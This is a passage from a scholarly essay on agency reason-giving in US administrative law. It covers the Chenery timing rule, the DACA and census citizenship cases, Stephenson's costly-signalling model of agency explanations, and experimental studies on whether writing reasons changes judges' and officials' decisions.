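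That left only Duke's reasons. The legal objection to DACA mainly concerned work permits and other benefits, but Duke had not considered ending those and keeping the protection from deportation. She also had not considered how much people had come to rely on the programme. Roberts compared her silence about the narrower option to NHTSA's silence about airbags.

Justice Kavanaugh would have counted Nielsen's memorandum. Oyez's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* summarises his view that she had reasonably explained the decision. He argued that the ban on late reasons is meant for arguments that lawyers make up in court, whereas Nielsen headed the department. He saw little sense in ignoring her explanation and then sending the case back so that her department could explain itself.

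Frankfurter's 1943 argument does not answer this, because he worried that judges would make a policy choice that belonged to the agency, and Nielsen spoke for the agency. Roberts instead had to argue that the people affected must be able to respond to an agency's reasons "fully and in a timely manner", and that courts should not have to review reasons that keep changing.

There was also a more specific reason not to attribute Nielsen's arguments to Duke. *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (Eidelson 2021) cites a press report that Duke "did not want her name on" the policy arguments that opponents of immigration in the administration had proposed. (Eidelson was co-counsel for some of the challengers in the case.) If the report is right, Nielsen was defending Duke's decision with the kind of reasons that Duke had refused to give.

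In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the government chose to decide again. Under the "Remain in Mexico" policy, the Trump administration had sent some asylum seekers back to Mexico to wait for their hearings. Alejandro Mayorkas, President Biden's Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the policy in June 2021. Texas and Missouri sued, and a district judge found that his explanation was inadequate and that his decision violated the immigration statute. In October, Mayorkas withdrew his June decision and ended the policy a second time, with a much longer explanation. He now conceded that the policy had probably reduced migration, but said that the harm it did to people was unjustifiable.

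An appeals court treated the October documents as a late defence of the June decision. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Roberts held that Mayorkas had made a new decision, so he could give new reasons for it. The Court also rejected the district judge's reading of the statute, but it left the lower courts to decide whether the new reasons were good enough.

What Mayorkas did differed little from what Nielsen had done. Nielsen could have issued a new decision ending DACA in June 2018 with almost the same memorandum, but she would have had to adopt the decision as her own instead of defending a predecessor who had said the law required it. The lost time also mattered, because the Trump administration left office in January 2021 without completing a new termination, and DACA survived. The SEC had faced no such deadline in *Chenery*.

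The states also argued that Mayorkas did not have an open mind in October. Roberts replied that reaching the same result twice does not show a closed mind. An official may therefore settle on a policy, lose in court, have his staff build a better case for it and adopt it again. The *Chenery* rule does not prevent this because it concerns only when reasons are given.

### Whether the ban on late reasons wastes effort

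Chenery concerned an order against particular people. In the 1970s, courts extended its rule to general regulations made through notice and comment, which Shapiro and Murphy (2016), in *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable*, think was a serious mistake. (This is Sidney Shapiro, not the Martin Shapiro who accused agencies of lying.) They argue that the ban on late reasons leads to the defensive drafting McGarity complained of, because agencies cannot fill gaps in their explanations later. Companies that oppose a regulation have an incentive to bury the agency in comments and then sue over minor points it failed to answer. Courts then strike down sensible regulations because of gaps the agency could easily have filled.

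Their solution is to let an agency defend a rule in court with new reasons, as long as these rest on information that was open to public scrutiny during the comment period. They add that courts already do something similar when they sometimes leave a rule in force while the agency repairs a defective explanation, since the repair is also a reason given after the fact.

The proposal would have saved some rules that deserved saving. The SEC's 179 pages on share buybacks suggest that the drafting burden is real, and an agency that overlooked one minor comment among hundreds should be able to answer it in court. But under the proposal, NHTSA's lawyers in *State Farm* could have explained to the Supreme Court why an airbags-only standard was a bad idea, because airbags were an obvious part of the public debate. NHTSA would then have lost much of its incentive to think about airbags before cancelling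 the rule. Internal critics like those in Seidenfeld's account of the EPA would also lose influence.

The public also loses out if agencies have to disclose only their information on time and can add their arguments later. People who comment on a proposal could dispute the studies an agency cites, but not the arguments it has yet to make. A sensible compromise might let agencies answer peripheral objections late but require the original decision to include the main reasons and alternatives. Courts would then have to decide which objections are peripheral, and they already disagree about that.

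Even if courts had adopted the whole proposal, it would not have changed the result in *Chenery* or the DACA case. Neither decision went through notice and comment, so the public had no chance to examine the information behind it.

### The presumption against questioning officials

The *Chenery* rule determines which reason a court will examine, but not whether that reason actually motivated the official who gave it. Courts are normally reluctant to investigate an official's actual motives. The leading authority for this reluctance is *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the fourth Supreme Court decision in a dispute over the fees that livestock dealers could charge at the Kansas City stockyards.

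The Court had said in the first *Morgan* case, in 1936, that the official who decides must personally consider the evidence. So when the Secretary of Agriculture set the fees again, the dealers' lawyers questioned him at trial about how closely he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his staff. Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary should never have had to answer, because nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached his verdict and he thought administrators deserved the same respect.

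Without this presumption, cabinet officials could spend much of their time giving evidence about the many decisions that people challenge. Their staff would also be less frank if they expected opposing lawyers to ask about every conversation. But the presumption means that an agency can usually rely on its own account of its motives.

*Overton Park*, the 1971 case about a highway through a Memphis park, set out two exceptions to the rule against questioning officials about their reasons. If officials gave no formal explanation when they decided, a court may have to question them because it has no other way to learn their reasons. The government had tried to fill that gap with sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit, but the Court dismissed these as "post hoc" rationalizations. If officials did explain themselves at the time, a challenger must make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper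 behavior" before questioning them. Agencies therefore have a good reason to write explanations when they decide. But challengers must show bad faith before they can reach the files and memories that often hold the best evidence of it.

### The census citizenship question

The challengers in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) overcame this obstacle. In March 2018, Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask everyone whether they were citizens. Census Bureau staff had advised against the question because they expected fewer households with noncitizens to respond and thought existing government records would provide better data. Ross said he was acting on a request from the Department of Justice, which wanted detailed figures on citizens of voting age to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in elections.

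The record that the government first gave the court supported this story. But in June 2018, Ross added a short memorandum saying that he had begun considering the question soon after taking office in early 2017, and that his department had asked the Justice Department whether it would make the request. The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete, and the government eventually agreed to add more than 12,000 pages. The trial judge also allowed the challengers to question officials, including the acting head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, but the Supreme Court stopped them from questioning Ross.

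The new material showed that Ross had wanted a citizenship question from the start and had told his staff to get one added. One of his aides looked for another agency to request it. The aide asked the Department of Homeland Security and the office that runs the immigration courts, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act, and both declined. Ross then spoke to the Attorney General, and the Justice Department's civil rights division sent a request that drew heavily on material from Ross's staff. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department refused to meet.

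Each of these steps has an innocent explanation. Roberts accepted that new officials arrive with policies they want, look for allies and ask lawyers to help justify those policies. He said a court may not reject a decision merely because the official also had unstated or political reasons. But he thought the evidence as a whole did not fit Ross's explanation. The only reason Ross gave was voting rights, which had played almost no part in the decision until his department needed a reason. Roberts concluded that this reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the matter back to the department.

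Roberts and the four other conservative justices also held that adding the question would have been reasonable if the stated reason had been real. The explanation therefore passed the ordinary test for arbitrariness and failed only because it was a pretext, which makes the case an unusually clear test of whether the stated reason must be sincere. The four liberal justices joined Roberts on pretext, but Justice Breyer wrote for them that the choice was also unreasonable because it would have made the census less accurate for little benefit.

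Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, dissented on pretext. He said that the Court had never struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He thought the evidence showed ordinary policymaking, and warned that opponents of any controversial decision could now search an agency's files for signs of a hidden motive. Justice Alito thought that courts had no authority to review this kind of decision. Thomas's warning has some force, since many agency files must contain an email showing that an official chose a policy before working out the reasons for it. Roberts answered that the case was exceptional, and that courts should rarely see a record as extensive as this one.

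The ruling came days before the government's deadline for printing the census forms. Officials spent two weeks looking for another way to add the citizenship question. President Trump then gave up on including it in the 2020 census and told agencies to compile citizenship data from existing records.

Roberts never said what the real reason was. He did not need to, because the mismatch between the evidence and the government's explanation was enough to block the decision. The public therefore did not learn from the case why the government had wanted that decision.

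### Making officials answer for their choices

That outcome matters for Eidelson's interpretation of these cases, which is the most ambitious. He argues that in the DACA and census rulings the Supreme Court began to use judicial review to make governments face the political consequences of their choices. He thinks the Court began rejecting explanations that come too late, hide the real reason, or shift responsibility to someone else.

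He argues that people judge a decision partly by its reasons. If a man refuses to visit an elderly relative because he might infect her, we think better of him than if he wants to stay home and watch television. Similarly, ending DACA because the law requires it is very different from ending it because the people it protects do not deserve help. Trump had promised as a candidate to end the programme "immediately", but in office he disliked press coverage that made him look heartless. He left the Attorney General to announce the termination, and his press secretary called it "a legal decision". When senators pressed Nielsen to delay it, she told them that neither she nor the president had the authority. By refusing to consider her policy reasons, the Court required the administration either to keep relying on its legal argument or to start again and defend ending DACA as its own choice.

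This fits Roberts's statement in the census case that agencies must give "genuine justifications" that both courts and "the interested public" can examine. It also fits the better part of what happened in *Chenery*, where the SEC had to stop attributing its policy to earlier judges. Eidelson acknowledges that Stack had already proposed political accountability as the best justification for the timing rule.

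Oydanich reads the same two cases differently, arguing that Roberts leaves an agency's unstated political motives out of the analysis. Her reading fits the DACA ruling well, because the Court took Duke's legal reason at face value and found it incomplete. It is harder to reconcile with the census case, where the Court rejected adequate stated reasoning because of how officials had arrived at it.

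A more serious problem for Eidelson is that court rulings may not help the public hold anyone to account. Trump's promise to end DACA was well known, and few voters can have thought he was ending it reluctantly. The census ruling did not produce an honest explanation, and the DACA ruling did not lead to a completed termination that voters could judge. On the other hand, the administration repeated its legal excuse for months, which suggests it expected some people to believe it. Eidelson himself says that some of the objections have force and that the trend might not last. Both rulings were decided by one vote, and Roberts was the only justice who rested the census decision on pretext alone.

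A judge can enforce the timing rule by comparing the reasons in two dated documents, both of which the agency must produce to defend itself. To enforce the sincerity rule, she needs drafts, emails and testimony about how the decision was made, which an official with something to hide will not want to supply. The census challengers succeeded because Ross changed his story during the case and because his staff had written down their search for a reason. Officials who read the ruling could learn to be more honest, but they could also learn to avoid leaving such evidence by choosing their reason before they write to each other and settling the rest by telephone.

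## Why a costly explanation can inform a court that cannot judge it

When officials hide their real reasons well, a judge has little to go on except a long and polished document. Stephenson argues that the judge can still learn something from the document because the agency had to spend resources to produce it. For the sake of argument, he grants critics that judges understand nothing in the record and that agency staff can write a plausible case for any decision.

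He compares this to how economists explain advertising. A soft drink advertisement may contain no facts about the drink, but the company can only recover the cost if people keep buying it. By spending the money, the company shows that it expects them to. In the same way, an agency that assigns dozens of skilled people to an explanation probably cares a lot about the rule. This helps the judge if the rules an agency cares about most also tend to be the ones she would approve of.

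### The players and their moves

The model has two players, an agency and a court. A rule would bring a benefit, b. Only the agency can find out what b is, while the court knows just how likely each value is. The game goes as follows:

1. Chance sets b and determines whether the agency learns it. An agency that learns b is "informed", and the probability that this happens, p, measures the agency's expertise.
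2. The agency decides whether to issue the rule. If it doesn't, the game ends and both players get zero.
3. If the agency issues the rule, it chooses how much to spend on the explanation. This produces a signal, s, which is the visible quality of the explanation, such as its length, detail and polish.
4. The court sees s, but not b or the amount spent, and either upholds the rule or strikes it down.

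An informed agency pays s to produce a signal of size s. An uninformed agency pays (1 + t)s, where t is the extra cost of bluffing per unit of signal. For example, staff who don't understand a chemical need more time to write about it convincingly. Both kinds of agency pay whether they win or lose. If the court upholds an informed agency's rule, the agency gains b − s and the court gains b − j. If the court strikes it down, the agency loses s and the court gets zero.

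The number j measures how much more reluctant the court is than the agency. The agency wants any rule with b above zero, but the court wants only rules with b above j. Stephenson's example is a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that costs the economy $100 million a year. If OSHA is willing to spend $20 million to save a life, it will want any such rule that saves at least five lives a year. A court willing to spend only $10 million per life will want the rule only if it saves at least ten.

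When only informed agencies issue rules, the court upholds a rule if

E[b | b > s] ≥ j

The average benefit of the rules with a benefit greater than s must therefore be at least j. The court knows that no sensible agency would spend s to defend a rule worth less than s, so it can ignore those rules when it estimates b.

### A worked example

Suppose b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the agency always knows b, and j is 0.7. Without explanations, the agency would issue every rule, and the average benefit would be 0.5. This is less than 0.7, so the court would strike them all down.

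Suppose the agency can send a signal of 0.4. It will do this only if b is above 0.4, so the rules that reach the court have benefits between 0.4 and 1. Their average benefit is 0.7, which is just enough for the court to uphold them. An agency with a rule worth 0.3 could produce the same explanation and win, but it would give up 0.4 to gain 0.3.

An agency with a rule worth 0.9 also spends just 0.4, because spending more would gain it nothing. The court therefore can't distinguish an excellent rule from a barely worthwhile one. Half of the rules it upholds have a benefit b below 0.7, and it would have rejected these if it had known b.

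The court's expected gain is zero, because its gains from the good rules it upholds equal its losses from the bad ones. The agency's expected gain is 0.18, since it issues 60% of the possible rules and gains 0.3 on average from each. Whether this constrains the agency depends on what the court would do otherwise. The agency is better off by 0.18 than if the court struck down every rule, but worse off by 0.32 than if the court upheld every rule. The court is better off by 0.2 than if it upheld every rule.

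The court would do better if it could insist on a signal of 0.7, because it would then uphold only rules it wanted, for an expected gain of 0.045. But in the model it can't commit to this standard. If an agency sent a signal of 0.5, the court would infer an average benefit of 0.75 and prefer to uphold the rule. Agencies would therefore reduce the signal until it was back at 0.4. Real courts may be able to insist on a higher signal, since precedent partly commits them to a standard.

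Critics of hard-look review complain that agencies abandon rules because explaining them takes too much effort. Stephenson replies that the duty may be supposed to work this way. In the example, the agency abandons the 40% of rules with benefits below 0.4, all of which a fully informed court would have rejected. But averaged over all possible rules, the agency spends 0.24 on explanations, which is more than the 0.18 it gains. Stephenson says that whether this is a serious waste depends on what the staff would otherwise have done with their time.

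### What makes the court demand more

The signal the agency needs rises with the court's reluctance, at least over a range. In the example, a court with j of 0.5 or less upholds every rule without a signal. Above that, each increase of 0.1 in j raises the required signal by 0.2. If j is 0.9, the agency needs a signal of 0.8 and issues only a fifth of the possible rules. It still wins every case because it never issues a rule it expects the court to reject. This explains more precisely why the win rates Gersen and Vermeule counted are such a poor measure of how strict courts are.

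Sometimes an agency's decision to act is enough to persuade a sceptical court. Suppose a workplace rule is equally likely to save any number of lives from 0 to 20. OSHA wants the rule if it saves at least six lives, and the court wants it if it saves at least 12. With no other information, the court would expect the rule to save ten lives and would reject it. But if OSHA knows the true number and issues the rule, the court can infer that it saves at least six. The court's estimate rises to 13, so it upholds the rule without needing an explanation. A judge who cares only about results can therefore behave just like one who defers to experts out of modesty.

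An agency needs to spend less on its explanation as its expertise rises, again over a range. Stephenson changes the OSHA example so that the agency has only a 50% chance of learning how many lives the rule would save, and the court wants at least 11.5. If OSHA learned nothing, it would still issue the rule, because it would expect to save ten lives. The court therefore has to allow for the possibility that OSHA is guessing, and OSHA must spend the equivalent of two lives on its explanation. If OSHA always knew the answer, the court would expect the rule to save 13 lives, and OSHA would not have to spend anything. So an expert agency may produce a thinner explanation than a mediocre one, whereas we would expect a fuller one if explanations simply displayed what agencies know.

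When an agency's main problem is proving that it is informed, the extra effort of bluffing, t, reduces the effort an informed agency must put into its explanation. In the earlier example, benefits lie between 0 and 1, j is 0.6, and the agency has a 50% chance of learning b. An uninformed agency expects a benefit of 0.5, so it will spend up to 0.5 in effort to get the rule upheld. If bluffing takes no extra effort, an informed agency has to send a signal of 0.5 to set itself apart. If polish takes an uninformed agency twice as much effort, a signal of 0.25 is enough.

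### Reasons written after the decision

The court in this model learns from an explanation without believing any of it, so the explanation would be just as informative if the agency's staff had come up with every reason after the decision. Martin Shapiro's complaint that agencies mostly lie would not matter either, provided the lies took a lot of resources to produce. Stephenson thinks this resolves a tension in the critics' position. They say that explanations consume a great deal of agencies' resources and that judges learn nothing from them, but if both claims were true, it would be hard to see why agencies devote those resources to them.

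The theory gives less support to the *Chenery* rule, under which courts ignore reasons that an agency gives only after it has acted. A brief that government lawyers write after someone sues also costs money, so it too could show how much the agency wants its regulation. Courts need some other justification for ignoring late reasons, such as giving the public a chance to respond.

The signal also shows only how much an agency wants something, not why. The trouble that Wilbur Ross's staff went to over the citizenship question was good evidence that he cared about it, but it didn't show why he wanted it.

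### Whether the court wants what the agency wants

The argument fails if the court and the agency have opposite goals. Suppose a captured agency wants a rule to protect the companies it regulates from new competitors. The more the agency spends on the explanation, the more harm a judge should expect the rule to do. Stephenson accepts that his theory does not apply to an agency that cares only about things the court considers irrelevant. But he thinks most agencies share at least some of a court's goals, and that this is enough for the theory to apply.

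Stephenson illustrates this with an OSHA that cares about politics as well as safety. A rule might save 0 to 20 lives and bring political benefits that OSHA values as highly as saving another 0 to 20. OSHA wants the rule if the two together exceed 10. The court cares only about lives and wants at least 15 saved. He concludes that OSHA can persuade the court by spending resources it values as highly as saving 10 lives on its explanation.

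Stephenson's calculation is too optimistic because it treats every total as equally likely. If lives and politics vary independently, middling totals are more common than extreme ones, as with the sum of two dice. Spending 10 then raises the court's estimate to only about 13 lives, and OSHA would have to spend 15 to persuade it. Stephenson's main point survives, since higher spending still indicates more lives on average, but hidden motives mean OSHA must spend considerably more than he calculates.

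Tiller and Cross's *Modeling Agency/Court Interaction* makes a stronger objection. It replies to a companion article in which Stephenson argued that agencies can earn deference for their interpretations of statutes by using costly procedures, but the objection applies here too. A liberal court that learns how much a conservative agency values a rule may become more suspicious of the rule. A friendly court would uphold it without a signal. The signal can therefore help only when the judges disagree with the agency but not too strongly, and an agency usually can't tell in advance whether it will get such judges. Tiller and Cross's earlier study of appeals courts found that judges deferred to agencies' interpretations between 33% and 81% of the time, depending on the politics of the panel and of the decision.

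I think the middle group is bigger than Tiller and Cross suggest.

Even judges who dislike an administration's politics generally want safer workplaces and cleaner air, and most votes in Miles and Sunstein's study favoured the agency.

### Whether the court can see the effort

Judges also have to be able to estimate how much work went into an explanation. Stephenson thinks a judge can distinguish thousands of hours of skilled work from something "slapped together in a couple of days by some interns", even if she learns no more about the science from the first. Some opinions support him. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit upheld most of an OSHA rule on lead and praised the agency's "voluminous" and "extremely detailed" evidence. In 1993 another appeals court upheld an OSHA rule in an opinion that began by noting that the rule and its reasons filled 178 densely packed pages.

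But the SEC's rule on share buybacks failed in court despite the agency's 179 pages on it. Stephenson can explain occasional defeats as the agency misjudging the court or the court misjudging the agency's effort. But the judges in the SEC's case objected to particular gaps in the analysis, which suggests that they were reading for content. Stephenson thinks content probably matters too, and left it out only to isolate the effect of cost.

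Judges and officials do not describe what they do as signalling. Stephenson replies that used-car buyers don't need to know any economics to understand why a seller might be hiding something, and that judges would have reasons not to admit to judging an explanation by its length. This is plausible, but it means that testimony from judges and officials can't settle whether signalling takes place, and Stephenson did not test his predictions.

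The most useful prediction is that if judges respond to the cost of an explanation, a well-staffed agency will have to produce better explanations than a poor one, because it can write them more cheaply. Stephenson points out that this gives agencies an incentive to persuade courts that they are short of staff. If judges respond to content instead, the well-staffed agency can produce the same explanation as the poor one and save the money.

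A court that can't tell rich agencies from poor ones will make mistakes in both directions. In the example with j at 0.7, suppose half of all agencies are rich and can produce polish at half the usual cost. The court must then demand a signal of about 0.58 from every agency. Rich agencies spend 0.29 to produce it, and their rules have an average benefit of about 0.65, so the court would reject those rules if it knew who had written them. Poor agencies have to spend the full 0.58, so they give up rules that are worth more than some of those the rich agencies get through.

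Effort per decision is also a poor guide when an agency can handle many decisions together. In 1992 an appeals court struck down an OSHA rule that set exposure limits for 428 workplace chemicals, because OSHA had not explained the risk from each one. A judge who relied on effort as a signal would have found little behind any single limit, but OSHA may have dealt with the chemicals together simply because it was efficient.

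### When polish is almost free

Suppose the cost of polish falls by 90%. An explanation that used to cost the agency 0.4 now costs 0.04, so the agency issues every rule worth more than 0.04. The average benefit of these rules is 0.52. A court that has not noticed the change will uphold them all and lose an average of 0.18 on each, so it would do better to strike them all down.

Once the court notices, it can demand ten times as much polish. The agency's effort then returns to 0.4 and the court's estimate to 0.7. The documents are longer but convey the same information as before. This is why Stephenson thinks an agency gains only temporarily from getting better at writing explanations.

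This remedy stops working when the cost of polish reaches zero, because an agency with a worthless rule can then supply whatever polish the court demands as easily as one with an excellent rule. In practice the signal would fail sooner, because a judge can recognise only so much polish. If the most impressive explanation she can distinguish from a lesser one costs the agency less than 0.4, she cannot raise her standard far enough.

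The court then has to decide as if there were no explanation. If j is 0.7, it strikes everything down, and the agency loses its expected gain of 0.18. If j is 0.5 or below, it upholds everything, as it did before. Agencies can therefore be worse off when explanations take no effort to produce, which is relevant as they begin to draft rules with AI.

If explanations became easy to write only for agencies that understood the subject, a good explanation would still prove to a court that the agency was informed, though not that its rule was worth much. But a tool that lets anyone write convincingly about anything would remove this evidence as well. The court would have to check the content or look for something else the agency had given up for the rule. For example, Stephenson mentions that an agency could use political capital to promote a rule in public.

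Search warrants raise a similar problem. Stephenson cites the legal scholar Dripps, who suggested that searches under a warrant often succeed because the trouble of getting one discourages police from applying on weak suspicions. Some places make applying easier by letting officers do it by telephone. If Dripps is right, searches under telephone warrants should succeed less often, unless magistrates ask more of applicants. Stephenson warns that this would be difficult to test, because places that allow telephone applications may differ from others in ways that also affect how often searches succeed.

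### Reasons as a source of trust

In *The Reasoning State*, Edward Stiglitz (2022) gives a different account of why reasons are valuable. Voters can judge whether they want cleaner air, but they cannot tell whether a detailed pollution limit serves them or a lobby. They have good grounds to distrust a legislature that sets such limits, because it does not have to explain itself. The legislature can therefore set the broad goal and leave the details to an agency that must give reasons and defend them in court.

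On this view, legislatures delegate partly because agencies have a duty to give reasons. Stiglitz (2018) had already argued in *Delegating for Trust* that Congress may delegate to gain public trust as well as to use agencies' expertise. In *Reasoning for Votes*, Noll points out that this assumes voters will accept policies they like somewhat less in return for an open process based on evidence.

According to Stack's *Putting Agency Reason-Giving to the Test*, Stiglitz also found in experiments that people who had to give reasons made decisions that followed the law more closely, especially if they knew someone would review the reasons. Observers thought better of decisions that came with reasons, particularly when the decision looked dubious.

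That last result is only partly reassuring. Stiglitz (2022), in *Reasoning Dividends*, tried to separate the effect of the decision from that of the procedure around it and found that each increased trust, so an official might use a good explanation to win trust for a bad decision. If the duty also makes bad decisions rarer, the extra trust may be deserved on average, but this depends on whether reviewers can catch bad reasons.

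Stack notes that the experiments did not test whether people who give a reason stick to it in later decisions, which matters to a principal who wants to predict what an agent will do next. He also argues that Stiglitz's solution works only if courts accept agencies' reasonable interpretations of their statutes, since otherwise judges take over the choices that Congress delegated to agencies. *Loper Bright* has since made it harder for courts to defer in this way.

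Bernstein, in *Credible Reasoning, Contestation, and Dynamic Preference Production*, doubts that one can infer why legislators created agencies from the agencies' effects. She is more sympathetic to the claim that review improves reasoning. She and Cristina Rodriguez interviewed agency staff, who said they constantly gave reasons to colleagues, political appointees, interest groups and courts. Because the staff were describing their own work, the interviews are better evidence that officials exchange reasons than that the reasons change the outcome.

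*Empty Reasons?* (Stiglitz 2025) examines actual decisions by federal contracting officials. The officials had to give reasons for awarding certain contracts without competition, but only above a set contract value. Stiglitz used this threshold to estimate the requirement's effect and found that it made officials substantially more likely to open contracts to competition, as the law intended. It may also have reduced the number of contracts they awarded. Sophisticated organisations arranged contracts around the threshold, which suggests they took the requirement seriously enough to avoid it.

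Officials may have chosen competition because they had no good reason to avoid it, or because holding a competition was less trouble than writing a justification. If it was the paperwork that deterred them, a tool that wrote the justification would remove much of the effect.

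## Does having to give reasons change the decision? Evidence from experiments

An experiment can separate the effect of having to justify a choice from the effect of extra paperwork by making people write the same amount whatever they choose. Stiglitz's study of contracting officials could not do this. In an experiment with serving judges in China, Zhuang Liu (2018, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias*) found that dislike of a defendant had less influence on judges who wrote reasons before they decided.

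### Judges who wrote before deciding

An earlier version of the study, *Reason Writing Reduces Emotional Judging*, describes how 145 judges on a training course in Hangzhou read a short case in September 2016. Three men had robbed a woman of a handbag containing 80,360 yuan and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them in her car and knocked them down, killing one. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence, which meant an acquittal, or had gone too far, which meant manslaughter. They also chose a sentence.

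Some of the judges, selected at random, also read that the woman was a government official, that the money was a bribe she had solicited that day, and that a separate trial would deal with the bribery. This had no legal bearing on self-defence. But judges who decided straight away gave the corrupt official an average of 2.04 years and the ordinary woman 0.74. Judges who wrote reasons first gave them 0.96 and 0.62 years. Writing reasons cut the gap from about 1.3 years to about a third of a year, mostly because judges were more lenient towards the official.

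The estimate is imprecise because the comparison involved fewer than 100 judges, and the results are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about two years to nothing. The verdicts shifted in the same direction. Among judges who decided immediately, 71% convicted the official and 56% convicted the ordinary woman, compared with 57% and 60% among those who wrote first. But none of these differences in verdicts was statistically significant.

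Another group of judges wrote nothing but had to wait a minute before they could answer. They gave average sentences of 0.98 and 0.65 years, almost the same as the judges who wrote. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from slowing down. Judges who decided immediately spent 206 seconds on the case, those who had to wait spent 284, and those who wrote spent 322.

The judges who wrote reasons were also less confident in their decisions, averaging 64% compared with 72% for those who decided immediately. *Reason Writing Reduces Emotional Judging* treats this as a sign that the judges had begun to doubt their first reaction. A simpler explanation is that having to write down the best reasons for both acquittal and conviction showed them that the case was close.

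This instruction also makes the exercise different from an agency's task. An agency has to answer serious objections, but it writes its statement to defend one outcome.

The same judges decided a second case, about a waiter who stole 23,172 yuan while his employer owed him three months' wages. Some of them read that he had recently been in prison for theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. Reading this added roughly a year to the sentence, whether the judges decided immediately, wrote first or waited. So reflection did not make judges ignore everything unpleasant about a defendant. However, the writing task was also different in this case, because judges had to justify the sentence they were about to give without arguing the other side. We can't tell from the experiment whether that kind of writing would have weakened the effect of the bribe.

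### Smaller and patchier effects elsewhere

A larger study in Sweden found a much smaller effect. For *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (2018), Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues wrote to all 667 professional judges in the country's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges, who are members of the public. Replies came from 239 professionals and 372 lay judges. The survey asked how far an eyewitness's past conviction for arms trafficking should count against his credibility in an assault trial. Some judges first had to write down reasons for and against counting it.

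Among the professional judges who answered directly, 7 out of 143 thought the conviction counted clearly or strongly against the witness, compared with none of the 96 who wrote reasons. But 76% of one group and 79% of the other considered the conviction irrelevant, so there was little bias to remove. Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that writing reasons reduced the weight professional judges gave to the conviction, which they describe as weak evidence. For lay judges the probability was only 38%, even though they gave the conviction more weight to begin with.

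Even the small effect on professionals may not be real. The judges were free to throw the questionnaire away, and the researchers excluded anyone who was asked for reasons and gave none. That probably explains why the group that wrote reasons was so much smaller. If the most hurried judges dropped out of that group, the remaining ones would look more careful even if writing reasons had no effect.

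The wording of the request may matter too. Austria and Spain require juries to give reasons for their verdicts, as *Diverging Decisions* notes, and one aim of such procedures is to make verdicts less arbitrary. *Accountability in Legal Decision-Making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2022) compared several versions of the request using a fictional murder case. Some participants had to justify their verdict, some had to explicate it by setting out how they had reached it, and some had to try to falsify the case against the defendant. Participants who had to explicate or falsify used more of the evidence that pointed to innocence than a control group did, but those who had to justify did not. The instructions made no clear difference to whether people thought the defendant guilty. Someone reading the explanations would have seen the evidence treated more fairly and might have wrongly concluded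 that the decisions were fairer too.

Having to give reasons also seems to reduce some errors but not others. In *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases*, Chen and Libgober (2022) asked a nationally representative sample of ordinary citizens to judge policies. Some had to give reasons, some had to attempt a simple cost-benefit analysis, and some did both. Giving reasons helped people pay attention to the size of a policy's benefits, which they otherwise tend to neglect, but it did almost nothing to stop them from favouring a policy because their own party had proposed it.

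Cost-benefit analysis reduced this partisanship, though the benefit seemed to come more from attempting the analysis than from getting it right. Chen and Libgober suggest that a procedure helps only if it interrupts the mental process that causes the error. People who follow politics already know their own party's arguments, so asking them for reasons may do little to interrupt that process. This result is discouraging for those who hope, as Pierce does, that a duty to give reasons will stop policy from swinging between the parties.

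In most of these experiments, the researchers could say in advance which influence was improper. This is harder to say when a legal rule conflicts with fairness in the individual case. Katz and Zamir (2025) write in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that earlier researchers had not examined whether giving reasons affects how readily judges depart from the rule in such cases. They designed four experiments to test this and published their plans in advance. They also tested whether bending a rule in a hard case affects a court's later rulings in easy ones, and whether giving reasons changes that effect.

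Even if having to give reasons changes decisions, it would not necessarily improve them. A judge who has to write an opinion may apply an unfair rule because the rule is easier to explain than an exception to it. Stiglitz found that people who gave reasons followed the law more closely, but that is an improvement only if their departures from the law would have been mistakes.

Explaining can also make a judgment worse. In an experiment by Wilson and Schooler (1991), students rated strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The average correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who simply tasted the jams and 0.11 for those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each one. Liu acknowledges this research in an earlier paper but argues that judging is an analytical task, so the problem should not arise. That may be right for judges, but agency decisions that depend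 on the tacit expertise Gersen and Vermeule describe may get worse if the expert has to rely on what she can put into words.

### Reasons constructed after the choice

The classic evidence that people can construct reasons without realising it comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and then explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Nobody volunteered that the position had mattered, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible reason for them.

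In the "choice blindness" experiments, people defended choices they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had.

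Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) then did something similar with moral opinions. They asked 160 people to mark how far they agreed with a series of statements and secretly reversed the meaning of two of them. When participants read their answers back, 69% missed at least one of the changes, and many then argued for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

These choices were quick and had no consequences. The stockings were also identical, so any reason based on quality was bound to be wrong. An official who has spent a year on a regulation probably knows much more about why she favours it.

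Experiments with judges suggest that even trained people working with serious material can give reasons that leave out what influenced them. *Reason Writing Reduces Emotional Judging* describes one by Spamann and Klöhn (2016), who gave judges realistic legal papers and varied how sympathetic the defendant was. The judges were more likely to convict an unsympathetic defendant, but in their written reasons they discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned his character. Judges can also give something more weight in their reasons than it had in their decisions. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel 2022), a survey of the experimental evidence, reports that judges in systems with binding precedent sometimes say they follow it when they do not.

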